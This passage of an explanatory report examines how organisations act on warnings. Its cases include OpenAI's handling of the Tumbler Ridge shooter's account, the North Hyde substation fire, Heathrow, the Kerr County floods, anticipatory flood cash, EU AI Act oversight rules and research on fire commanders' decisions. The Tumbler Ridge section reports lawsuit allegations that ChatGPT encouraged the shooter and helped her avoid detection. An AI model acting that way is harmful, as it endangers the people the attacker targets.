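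Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Eby had earlier asked for a national reporting threshold so that companies would not each set their own.

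#### What the lawsuits added

Victims and their families have sued OpenAI. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that in June 2025 the company's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the executive named in the complaints was not involved in the decision.

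No court has settled this dispute, and the answer affects how to interpret the case. If the plaintiffs are right, the people closest to the evidence correctly judged the threat credible, and the failure came afterwards. If OpenAI is right, its staff disagreed about an ambiguous case and its leaders applied the existing rule.

In December 2026 a judge in California ordered the release of the user's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The government of British Columbia is among those suing. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' filings, which quote discussions of several mass killings and scenes that the plaintiffs say closely resembled the eventual attack. The plaintiffs also count more than 100 questions about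 explosives and modifying guns and magazines between June 2025 and February 2026. They allege that the chatbot encouraged her and helped her avoid detection.

OpenAI answers that the plaintiffs have quoted selectively. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's request to dismiss the case, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90% after she complained about a new version in the autumn of 2025. It argues that psychotherapists have a special legal duty to warn when a patient threatens a specific person, but that chatbot companies do not.

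The refusals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards often worked. They are also a warning sign, since few users can have received so many. But the total covers all her use, and reviewers in June 2025 could have seen only the refusals made by then.

| | At OpenAI in June 2025 | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Several days of messages describing gun violence | Many more conversations, some of them after the ban |
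| Likelihood of an attack | Staff disagreed | She killed eight people in February 2026 |
| Police history | Apparently unknown to the reviewers | Police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns |
| Use of ChatGPT | The company had banned her account | She had opened a second account, which OpenAI found after her name became public |
| Reporting rule | Credible and imminent risk, which leaders judged the case did not meet | More flexible criteria, which OpenAI says the case would meet |

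The police history is the strongest argument for a report, but OpenAI's reviewers probably had no way to learn of it. The police could not see the conversations. As at Pearl Harbor, different organisations held different parts of the information. A message to the police would have brought those parts together, though nobody can know what officers would have done next. They already knew about her, and some of their visits may have taken place after June 2025.

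Ansoff's explanation fits the decision better than noise or normalisation. The automated system had found the account and a dozen people were discussing it, so noise does not explain the decision. There is also little sign of normalisation, since the messages alarmed the staff who read them. The company seems to have had two responses available, a ban and a police report, with little in between. The ban was quick and easy, but it meant OpenAI could no longer monitor that account, while the person could still open another. A middle course might have included getting an outside specialist's opinion, setting a date for a second look and searching for a new account. OpenAI has since adopted or promised measures close to the specialist's opinion and the search.

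British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating, and the findings could still change this account. In October 2026, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

### The North Hyde moisture reading

Staff at OpenAI had to interpret what a stranger had written, whereas the owner of North Hyde, an electricity substation in west London, already had a handbook that covered how to interpret the warning sign there. A transformer at North Hyde caught fire late on 20 March 2025, and the resulting power cut affected 71,655 customers and led Heathrow Airport to close. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) investigated for the government and the energy regulator. Its *North Hyde Review* (2025) found that moisture had most likely got into a bushing, an insulated connector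 that carries high-voltage current into the transformer, and caused a short circuit that set the oil alight.

The owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, had evidence of moisture in that bushing almost seven years earlier. Oil samples taken during maintenance in July 2018 gave a category 1 reading, the highest level in the company's guidance, which meant "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". Under the guidance, staff should have kept the transformer out of service until they had replaced the bushing or taken other precautions. Staff entered the reading in the company's online system, but the company did not take the precautions.

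NESO found that the company's controls were ineffective and later failed to reveal that the reading had gone unanswered. In its analysis of the transformer, NESO does not explain why nobody acted in 2018. It describes no meeting where engineers debated the risk and no manager who decided to accept it, so the warning is better described as lost than rejected.

The company had several chances to find the reading again. In December 2020 it issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling, but did not require staff to check existing records against it. It planned maintenance for October 2021, then postponed it for higher-risk work elsewhere. It tried again in October 2022, but a problem with a neighbouring transformer prevented the work. In September 2024 it had to keep North Hyde in service because of a defect at a nearby substation. It later postponed a May 2025 date to November. Oil sampling was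 not part of this basic maintenance, but NESO thought engineers could have used the outage to take samples.

Each postponement had a reason, and the company's policy allowed for them. The company aimed to keep 85% of its assets within their normal maintenance cycle and to manage the rest through risk assessments. In 2023 it lengthened the interval for basic maintenance from four years to five, which postponed this transformer's deadline by a year. Vaughan's account fits these delays well, because people following reasonable rules gradually came to accept a longer wait. It doesn't explain how the reading was handled, since nobody appears to have re-examined it and declared it safe.

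Other measurements were reassuring. The company scored the transformer at 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its working life, but the score left out bushings because engineers can replace them. From December 2022, staff surveyed the transformer every three months for radio interference and unusual heat, as a precaution because its maintenance was overdue. These surveys could not detect moisture, though they might have picked up problems that moisture caused. The last one, in December 2024, raised no concerns, and the next was due three days after the fire.

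Hindsight affects this case less than it affects Tumbler Ridge. The company missed a step that the guidance in force in 2018 required, and we can see that without knowing about the fire. Hindsight could still make the reading seem more dangerous than it looked at the time. The "imminent" fault took six years and eight months to cause a fire, and the last fire on a transformer of this type in service on the company's network had been in 2013. Category 1 readings may often be followed by years without a failure. A fair estimate of the risk would need the history of every bushing with such a reading, and the company has begun to review all its recorded oil samples.

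NESO recommends stronger controls for following up known problems, including regular reviews of outstanding items, and asks owners to consider continuous monitoring of critical equipment. Continuous monitoring might have detected electrical arcing before the fire. The company already had funding for it at some sites, but North Hyde did not meet its criteria. Follow-up seems more urgent than monitoring. An AI system that watched every bushing would produce many more readings, but they would be of little use in a database where even the most serious problems could wait for years.

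On the night of the fire, the automatic protection equipment disconnected the transformer in about 110 milliseconds. It was set up to act on what it measured without approval. The moisture reading would lead to action only if someone read the record and arranged the work.

### Forecasting political crises

Companies and governments also use AI to look for weak signals of war and unrest. Forecasters have an advantage over people who write case histories because they state a probability before the outcome and can count every prediction that fails. But their work is difficult because the most useful warnings concern the rarest events.

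*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, 2022) examines outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful countries, which are much harder to predict than repeat conflicts. Countries that have recently had a war are much more likely to have another, so a model can score well overall largely by naming places that everyone already worries about. Mueller and Rauh used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, then trained a machine-learning model to estimate the risk of conflict from changes in those topics.

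Rarity limits such a model just as it limits the distribution company's alerts. Suppose that conflict breaks out in three of 150 peaceful countries in a year. A model that catches two of the three and wrongly flags a tenth of the others will name about 17 countries, 15 of which will stay peaceful. An official looking back after one of the two conflicts it caught will find that the model had given a warning, but an official reading the list in January cannot tell from it which two of the 17 countries matter.

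More capable AI systems can read far more than newspapers and may separate the cases better. But they still have few past outbreaks in peaceful countries to learn from, and a forecaster who tests them on old events must check that their training data did not include the outcome, so that the test does not reward hindsight.

A list that is mostly wrong can still be worth using. Mueller and Rauh combined their forecasts with a simple model of a decision-maker who pays for prevention. They estimated that prevention would save a lot compared with waiting for conflict to start, even if it was not very effective. The result depends on their assumptions about what prevention costs and achieves, and it is a much better argument for early diplomacy or aid in several countries at once than for evacuating staff from all 17.

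## Who is told, and who may decide

A warning can also stall after someone has noticed and believed it, because nobody with the authority to act has heard about it. At the distribution company, escalation takes 90 of the 165 minutes between the start of the intrusion and the decision, longer than any other stage.

An organisation can shorten this stage by agreeing an escalation rule beforehand. The rule starts with a trigger, a condition that whoever is on duty can recognise without a debate. It names the person to call and sets a deadline for acknowledging the call, since a sent message does not show that anyone has read it. If the deadline passes, the caller moves on to a named deputy. The rule also states what each person may decide alone. A version for the distribution company could look like this:

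| Trigger | Person to call | Deadline | Deputy | May decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system raises an alert | IT duty manager | 5 minutes | Second duty manager | Suspend remote logins and disconnect backups |
| A check finds something suspicious | Chief operating officer | 10 minutes | Head of warehousing | Shut down the order system |
| A shutdown begins | Chief executive | 30 minutes | Finance director | Make a public statement |

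Suppose the analyst finishes the check at minute 30 and calls the operating officer, who doesn't answer. At minute 40 the analyst calls the head of warehousing, who answers just before the second deadline, at minute 50. Even with these delays, escalation takes 20 minutes instead of 90, and the company reaches a decision after 95 minutes instead of 165.

Passing the call to a deputy saves time only if the deputy has the same authority as the operating officer, and can do more than take notes and keep ringing. The deputy must also be likely to answer when the operating officer doesn't. If each of them misses one night call in five, for unrelated reasons, both will miss one call in 25. But a public holiday can keep both away from their phones, and an intruder may have disabled the phone system. If the deadline is short, the operating officer may ring back at minute 55 to find the head of warehousing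 already in charge, so the rule should state in advance which of them then decides.

Under this rule, the chief executive hears about a shutdown only after it has begun. One of the best-known closures of 2025 happened this way, though some chief executives would object to being told so late.

### Heathrow's closure

Heathrow Airport's closure followed a fire and a power cut. In the Kerr County, Texas, floods described below, human forecasters issued the warnings after studying radar and rain gauges. Because neither case began with an AI alert, they show how people pass on an urgent warning but not whether those people would have trusted one from a machine.

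The fire at North Hyde, where nobody had acted on the moisture reading, cut power to much of Heathrow late on 20 March 2025. According to Calder's *Heathrow boss slept until 6.45am on day of power shutdown*, an emergency alarm call went to chief executive Thomas Woldbye's phone at 00:21. He slept through it because the phone had gone into silent mode without his knowing. Javier Echave, the chief operating officer, rang him repeatedly and got no answer. At 01:15 Echave closed the airport until 23:59 that night. Woldbye found out at about 06:45.

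The closure stranded more than 200,000 passengers and forced about 120 aircraft already flying to Heathrow to divert. Echave had made the decision 54 minutes after the alarm call. He had the authority because the airport's operating licence from the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, named him as the responsible individual. If Heathrow had reserved the decision for its chief executive, staff might have waited another five and a half hours for an answer, while the crews of the diverted aircraft needed to know where to land.

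Heathrow's board asked Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary, to review what had happened. Taylor, in *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown*, reports that Kelly concluded that closing the airport was "the only reasonable decision available" and that Woldbye's absence had "no impact" on it. The passage Calder quotes on the second point relies on the two executives, neither of whom thought the decision would have changed. Both had an interest in saying so, but they were probably right because much of the airport had no power.

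Kelly is also a non-executive director of Heathrow. Heathrow Reimagined, a campaign group that represents British Airways, Virgin Atlantic and others, complained that the review let the airport "set and judge by its own standards" and did not address poor contingency planning. This criticism carries less weight on whose name was on the licence, which anyone can check, than on whether the airport could have reopened sooner. That second question mattered most to the airlines and is harder for an outsider to check. Engineers had restored power and tested critical systems in two terminals by 13:00, but the first repatriation flights did not operate until 18:00. Kelly thought parts of the airport might have opened up to a couple of hours earlier, for limited operations only, and that most of the cancellations would still have happened.

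Echave's authority did not guarantee that he had all the information he needed. *The Kelly Review* (2025), by the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, quotes another of Kelly's findings. Technical staff knew that the airport was vulnerable to losing one of its power supplies, but people outside that team knew less about how long such an outage might last, even though the length of the closure depended on it.

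Even so, the case supports the idea that delegated authority can matter more than reaching the person at the top. At Heathrow, Echave could both answer the phone and make the decision. If Echave's phone had been silent too, the airport would have needed someone else with the same authority. Kelly recommended that Heathrow consider a second means of contacting key people, and the airport has since adopted one. That reduces the risk of failing to reach the chief executive, but it would be a poor substitute for letting someone else decide.

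### The Kerr County floods

Early on 4 July 2025, a public holiday, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County and killed 117 people there, 37 of them children. The US National Weather Service had warned of flooding, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes when and how it did so. Officials' testimony to Texas lawmakers, along with city and emergency-call records that journalists obtained, covers much of the local response.

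| Time | River and forecasters | County and city |
|---|---|---|
| 13:18, 3 July | Flood watch for eight counties, with no phone alert | |
| 01:14, 4 July | Flash flood warning to phones, broadcasters and weather radio | Sheriff and emergency coordinator asleep |
| About 03:00 | River reaches flood stage at Hunt | Emergency calls begin soon afterwards |
| 03:39 to 03:43 | Forecasters ring the coordinator and the sheriff's office without success | |
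| 04:03 | "Flash flood emergency" sent to phones around Hunt | |
| 04:20 | | Sheriff wakes |
| 04:32 | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office | |
| 05:02 | | County sends its own alert about flooding in Hunt |
| 05:10 | River crests at Hunt at 37.5 feet | |
| 05:30 | | A call from the city wakes the coordinator |
| 05:34 | Second emergency alert, covering Kerrville | |
| About 06:00 | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville | |
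| 06:19 | Forecasters reach the coordinator | |

The county's alert went out three hours and 48 minutes after the first federal warning to phones, and eight minutes before the river crested at Hunt. The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025) adds that it is unclear who authorised the county's alert. The federal warning went automatically to phones in the area, but people generally had to sign up to receive the county's messages.

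William Thomas, the county's emergency management coordinator, testified that he was ill in bed. CBS News' *Kerr County emergency official says he was sick and asleep* reports that he said his supervisors and sheriff's office leaders knew he was off duty. The forecasters tried his number at 03:39 and again at 04:42, so they apparently did not know this or had no one else to call. Sheriff Larry Leitha was asleep until 04:20, according to KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). Rob Kelly, the county judge and its top executive, was out of town, according to the Associated Press' *Kerr County's top leaders were asleep, out of town during initial hours* (2025). If the county had appointed a deputy for Thomas that night, there is little sign that the forecasters could reach that person.

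The warnings also went to many people, none of whom had to confirm receiving them. The forecast office emailed reports to about 1,970 contacts at 14:22, 20:32 and 02:45. It posted updates on a chat platform where some county officials had no account. Forecasters began telephoning the county at about 03:38, nearly two and a half hours after the first warning to phones at 01:14 and more than half an hour after the river had reached flood stage at Hunt. A rule requiring someone in the county to acknowledge that first warning within, say, 15 minutes would have revealed the lack of a response about an hour and a half before the river reached that level.

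It is less certain what an official awake at 01:14 would have done. The forecast office labelled all its flash flood warnings "considerable" or "catastrophic" so that every one would reach people's phones, which made it harder to tell an exceptional flood from an ordinary one. *The Monster in the Canyon* (2026), from the local publication Kerr County Lead, counts the 01:14 warning as the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020. The previous eight had expired without mass casualties. An official with this history in mind might well have chosen to watch the river rather than evacuate campsites in the dark.

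The same history is a good reason to wake somebody. Nine warnings in about five and a half years would have meant fewer than two disturbed nights a year, a small burden compared with the possible loss. The person on call could then have watched the river gauge and telephoned the camps, and could have ordered an evacuation when the evidence became stronger.

Hunt was already flooding when the forecasters declared an emergency at 04:03, but Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, still had nearly two hours. The first phone warning covering Kerrville came at 05:34, which gave residents 26 minutes, compared with 106 at Hunt. The forecasters had issued river flood warnings for Kerrville at 03:33 and 04:46, but that type of warning does not trigger phone alerts. A county official who was awake and had authority to send alerts could have warned residents sooner.

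The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather service's parent agency, objected to judging the forecasters by single locations. It pointed out that the office had averaged 99 minutes' warning across 43 flood events that week, above the service's 65-minute goal. The inspectors replied that an average hides places that get much less notice. They are right if the purpose is to plan a response, because Kerrville could not use the extra minutes that Hunt had.

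Kerr County flooded again in July 2026. By then the river authority had installed six sirens and a dashboard of rainfall and river levels, and forecasters had begun briefing local officials days before the flood. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports two confirmed deaths across the state, one in Kerr County. Kerrville's mayor said information from the new tools had saved lives. He may be right, but a comparison with the 2025 flood cannot prove it, because the 2026 flood developed over several days, often in daylight, and the river rose much less where most of the 2025 damage had occurred.

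### Money released by a forecast

The responses at Heathrow and in Kerr County both depended on somebody making a decision in the middle of the night. Aid agencies have tried deciding before the emergency starts. In this approach, called anticipatory action, they agree on a forecast threshold, a set of actions and a budget. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the money goes out without further debate.

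In 2020, the UN tested a plan for acting on flood forecasts along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, set two triggers at the Bahadurabad river gauge. The agencies would begin preparing when a ten-day forecast gave a more than 50% chance that the flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days, a level expected about once in five years. They would send cash and other help when a separate five-day forecast showed the water rising more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. People checked the forecasts, which came from models of weather and river flow.

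The plan also settled who would do what. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent logged the forecasts twice a day and would announce a trigger by email and in a WhatsApp group. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund would then immediately send approval letters that its head had cleared in advance. The UN's senior official in the country could call a meeting, but its purpose was to coordinate the work. Because bank transfers were too slow, the agencies arranged to spend their own money first and claim it back from the fund later.

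The head of the fund approved the plan on 26 June. The ten-day forecast crossed its threshold on Saturday 4 July, and the fund allocated the money within four hours, its fastest allocation ever, according to *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021). The same day, the national five-day forecast showed the river falling, so a committee that met that afternoon could reasonably have decided to wait a few days. The second trigger followed on 11 July, and the river passed the activation level on 14 July, a day earlier than forecast.

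Payments began on 14 July, two days before the river peaked at the gauge. More than half of the 23,434 households that received cash got it on the first day, though some payments did not go out until 30 July. Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food. In 2019, cash from the same fund reached families 100 days after the peak. The agencies saved most of this time by preparing the money and approvals in advance, since a better forecast alone could not have removed such a long delay. The first payment still came three days after the second trigger, partly because staff had to phone tens of thousands of households to check their details.

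Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, compared families who received the cash with similar families who missed out because they had no working account with the one mobile payment company the World Food Programme used. Three months later, children in the families with cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day. Those families had also been more likely to move people and animals to safety before the flood. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. It also compared early cash with no cash, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from paying early rather than from paying at all.

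#### What a false trigger costs

Ahmadul Hassan, who monitored the forecasts for the pilot, also checked how the triggers would have worked in earlier years. Since 1987, the ten-day forecast would have started preparations five times, but the river reached the second trigger in only two of those years. Three other times, the river reached the second trigger without any ten-day warning. The numbers are small, and Hassan was assessing a system he had helped to run, but they suggest that the readiness trigger often gives false alarms and often fails to give a warning when it should.

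The agencies could tolerate this because a false readiness trigger costs little. They had agreed to keep preparation costs to a minimum, and if no second trigger followed by 31 October, they would return whatever they had not spent. They would lose only the cost of some phone calls, planning meetings and trips to move supplies from warehouses. A false second trigger would cost more because nobody could easily take back cash from tens of thousands of mobile wallets, although very poor families would still have had good use for it.

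If the readiness trigger was missed and only the five-day forecast crossed its threshold, the plan still allowed payments. But the Red Cross would have had too little time to run its part of the programme, and other agencies might have delivered some supplies after the flood.

Under a strict rule, agencies must also withhold help in some cases where people might want it. On 29 June 2020, three days after the head of the fund had approved the plan, the river rose above the activation level and stayed there for 39 hours. The agencies paid nothing because the forecast had not shown it staying there for the required 72 hours. In 2021 and 2022 the forecasts never reached the thresholds, and *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* confirms that the fund released no money. Someone must be willing to defend these decisions, or officials will start overriding the rule whenever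 they feel enough sympathy for the people affected.

Thresholds also go out of date. The designers took the water level that long-term records suggested the river would reach about once in ten years, then lowered it by 15 centimetres to allow for forecast errors. The river exceeded the lowered threshold in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, possibly because of climate change or silt in the channel. A company that uses an AI score as a trigger could face the same problem much sooner, because a software update may change what a score of 90 means. It would need to retest the threshold after every update, and it will rarely have records that go back to 1987.

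### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The distribution company can choose its own escalation rule, but for some AI systems the law will also set conditions on how people oversee them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

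- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults or unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing most systems must be able to stop them but does not have to approve every action. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

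Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An analyst who can see an alert but has no authority to override the system would not meet this requirement. Neither article sets a deadline for acknowledging an alert or requires a deputy, so each organisation has to decide what happens when the authorised person is asleep.

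These duties do not apply yet. The original Act would have brought them into force for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain systems for critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028, a date also given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a notice of the political deal behind the amendments.

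An AI system that helps keep an electricity grid running safely would probably fall under the 2027 date. The distribution company's intrusion monitor probably would not, even if the company counted as critical infrastructure, because the Act's preamble says components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

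## How leaders read a situation when time is short

When the head of warehousing answers the phone at minute 50, she has the authority to shut down the distribution company's order system but knows almost nothing about the intrusion. Before she can use that authority, she needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. Fighter pilots used the term first. The engineer Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1988 and built a widely used model around those three levels.

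At the distribution company, perception means knowing that someone logged in to a purchasing account during the night and copied files from two servers. Comprehension means realising that the same account can reach the backups, so the intruder could destroy the copies the company would need to restore its data. Projection means estimating how soon encryption might start, and whether a disconnection that takes an hour would finish first. Each level depends on the one before, but a person can succeed at one and fail at the next. For example, a deputy with a complete list of affected servers may not realise that the backups are in danger.

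To measure awareness with Endsley's method, researchers stop a simulation at moments the participants cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions about each level. They might ask an air traffic controller where the aircraft are, which ones are too close together and which will soon need new instructions. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Critics object that this interrupts the task and tests memory, since a good controller may know where to look for a number without remembering it. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley reported that pilots could still answer five or six minutes after a freeze, and that the pauses did not noticeably change how well they flew. Other researchers leave the screens on and measure how quickly participants answer.

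A more basic objection is that the concept is circular. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), the psychologist John Flach pointed out that investigators often infer from an operator's mistake that the operator had lost awareness, then use the loss of awareness to explain the mistake. The freezing method partly avoids this because it scores awareness separately from the outcome, so researchers can test whether the scores predict good performance. Endsley reviewed the studies and found a strong link. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues replied that the review had left out statistically nonsignificant results and so overstated the link. The concept is useful for planning what a leader needs to find out, but "lost situational awareness" explains very little in an accident report unless the investigators also say what the person believed and why.

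People can also misjudge their own awareness. *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias* (Catherwood, 2022) studied British fire and rescue staff in high-pressure simulations. It suggests that a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew may explain some errors by well-trained staff. Stress may also bring out a habit of accepting too little information, which leads to misses, or too much, which leads to false alarms.

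### Losing track of an automated task

A person who watches software do a job often understands the job less well than someone who does it by hand. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers chose routes in a car-navigation task, with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The help ranged from none to full automation, where the program chose while they watched. At the levels in between, the program gave advice, waited for their approval, or went ahead unless they vetoed its choice. Then the program failed, and everyone had to choose without it.

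After the failure, volunteers who had only been watching took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood less of what those facts meant. Volunteers who kept some control over the decision lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Better screens alone would not solve the problem, because people who do not have to use information tend not to work out what it means.

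Later research suggests that automation can free attention as well as dull it, depending on which part of the job it takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and David Kaber (1999) had 30 people do a simulated control task and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but they then recovered poorly when it failed. When the computer chose between the options, however, their awareness was higher and their workload lower.

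In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described an "automation conundrum": the more reliable an automated system becomes, the less its overseers know about the situation and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Her slides for *Situation awareness and the future of automation* list reasons besides passive processing: people are poor at watching for rare events, they come to trust a system that usually works, and designers sometimes remove information that operators used to receive.

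Some researchers doubt that this pattern is general. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found only a few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people, with mixed results. Jamieson and Skraaning argue, based on 20 years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, that models of this kind have done little to help predict how operators perform. Trained operators in a realistic control room have more knowledge to fall back on than volunteers doing a new task, so the size of the loss in a real organisation is uncertain.

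Executives usually start from a worse position than any of these participants. Even the volunteers who only watched the navigation program saw the whole task. The head of warehousing has to work out what is happening from a phone call, after the monitoring system has raised the alert and an analyst has spent 20 minutes checking it. If the software can isolate computers by itself, the network may already have changed by then.

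### Recognising a pattern and testing one option

Textbook accounts of decision-making describe someone who lists the options, scores each one and picks the best. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed American fire commanders to find out what people do when they have seconds to choose. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports on 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, who described 32 difficult or unusual incidents, mostly fires. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. The commanders estimated that they made 78% of these decisions in under a minute.

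| How the commander decided | Oil pumping station fire | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

In 81% of cases, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that went with it. Most commanders did not feel they had made a decision, and interviewers often had to suggest an alternative before a commander could see that one had existed.

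Klein called the process recognition-primed decision-making. The commander recognises a familiar type of situation from cues such as the colour of the smoke and the age of the building. Recognition brings to mind a usual response and an expectation of what should happen next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response in this place. The commander adopts the response if it seems likely to work, amends it if it would nearly work, and moves on to the next one that comes to mind if it would fail. The commander never compares the options side by side, and so always has an action ready if time runs out.

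One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign below a highway overpass. He considered three pieces of equipment in less than a minute. He first imagined fitting the standard rescue harness from the front, but saw that turning her over would endanger both her and his crew. Fitting it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a second kind of strap for similar reasons, and could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to fasten themselves to a ladder, which buckles from behind.

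The woman slipped out of the belt, which was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and fell into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. People who use this method find an option that seems good enough, but they can miss a better one. The method is sensible when a few seconds' delay could kill someone, but less so for an operating officer choosing whether to spend 1.5 million on a shutdown, if ten minutes' thought might turn up a way to disconnect only some of the warehouses.

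Expectations also help a commander notice a mistake. In another case, a lieutenant led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the centre of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was becoming very hot but strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that heat, sound and water did not fit together as they normally do.

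The pumping station fire burned for almost a week, and the local firefighters had never faced anything like it. They recognised what to do in only 10 of 22 decisions (45%), compared with 87% elsewhere, and eventually brought in consultants. Unfamiliarity is probably one reason, but they also had hours for many of these decisions and made them in groups, and either could have led them to compare options more. An executive team in a major crisis likewise faces an unfamiliar problem, works as a group and has somewhat more time than a fire crew usually does.

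The interviews have weaknesses. Commanders described events from memory, sometimes more than five years later, and may have forgotten options they considered briefly. The researchers largely inferred where the decision points were, and did not formally test whether two people would classify them the same way. They also studied how commanders decided rather than whether they decided well, and noted errors of judgement in some incidents.

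### British fire commanders on camera

*An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015) used head-mounted cameras to record 23 British incident commanders at 33 real emergencies, which avoided relying on the commanders' memories. Official guidance at the time assumed that a commander would assess the scene, form a plan and then act. The researchers sorted the footage into those three activities and counted how often each one followed another.

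In the first incident recorded for each commander, assessment led straight to action 78% of the time on average. Even at the start, when the researchers thought commanders might plan more, the first assessment led directly to action in 27 of the 33 incidents. An average incident contained about 41 spells of assessment, 17 of action and between five and six of planning. Commanders also seldom spoke about how the incident might develop, the level of situational awareness called projection.

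Time pressure does not seem to be the main reason. Commanders behaved in much the same way at incidents with little risk and no deadline, such as one where loose metal hung from a storm-damaged roof above an area already closed. Each group had only 9 to 13 incidents, but there was no sign that commanders used spare time to plan. The camera could record only what a commander said and did, so some may have planned silently, but a crew cannot follow or correct a plan it has not heard.

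Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, then tried to change the habit. They gave half of a group of experienced commanders an hour of standard training. The other half spent the hour learning to ask three questions before acting: why am I doing this, what do I expect to happen, and are the benefits worth the risks? Soon afterwards, all the commanders dealt with a simulated incident. The researchers ran the experiment three times, with 46 commanders in virtual reality, 10 on a training ground with real crews and equipment, and 24 at a disused building they had set on fire.

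Commanders with standard training again tended to go straight from assessment to action. In virtual reality, those who had learned the questions were more likely to plan next than to act, and in the other two experiments they were about equally likely to do either. They also spoke more about what might happen next, doing so about five times per incident at the burning building, compared with once for the standard group. On the training ground, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The question about risk had the least effect. Commanders who had learned the questions talked about goals roughly twice as often as the standard group in all three experiments, but they clearly talked more about risks and benefits only at the burning building.

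The questions did not measurably slow anyone down. The researchers timed how quickly commanders responded to surprises, such as a failed water supply.

| Experiment | Standard training | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 5.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Training ground | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Burning building | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 24 commanders at the burning building, the experiment could not rule out a real delay of about a second. That delay can matter to a fire crew, but it would make no difference to an executive with half an hour to decide.

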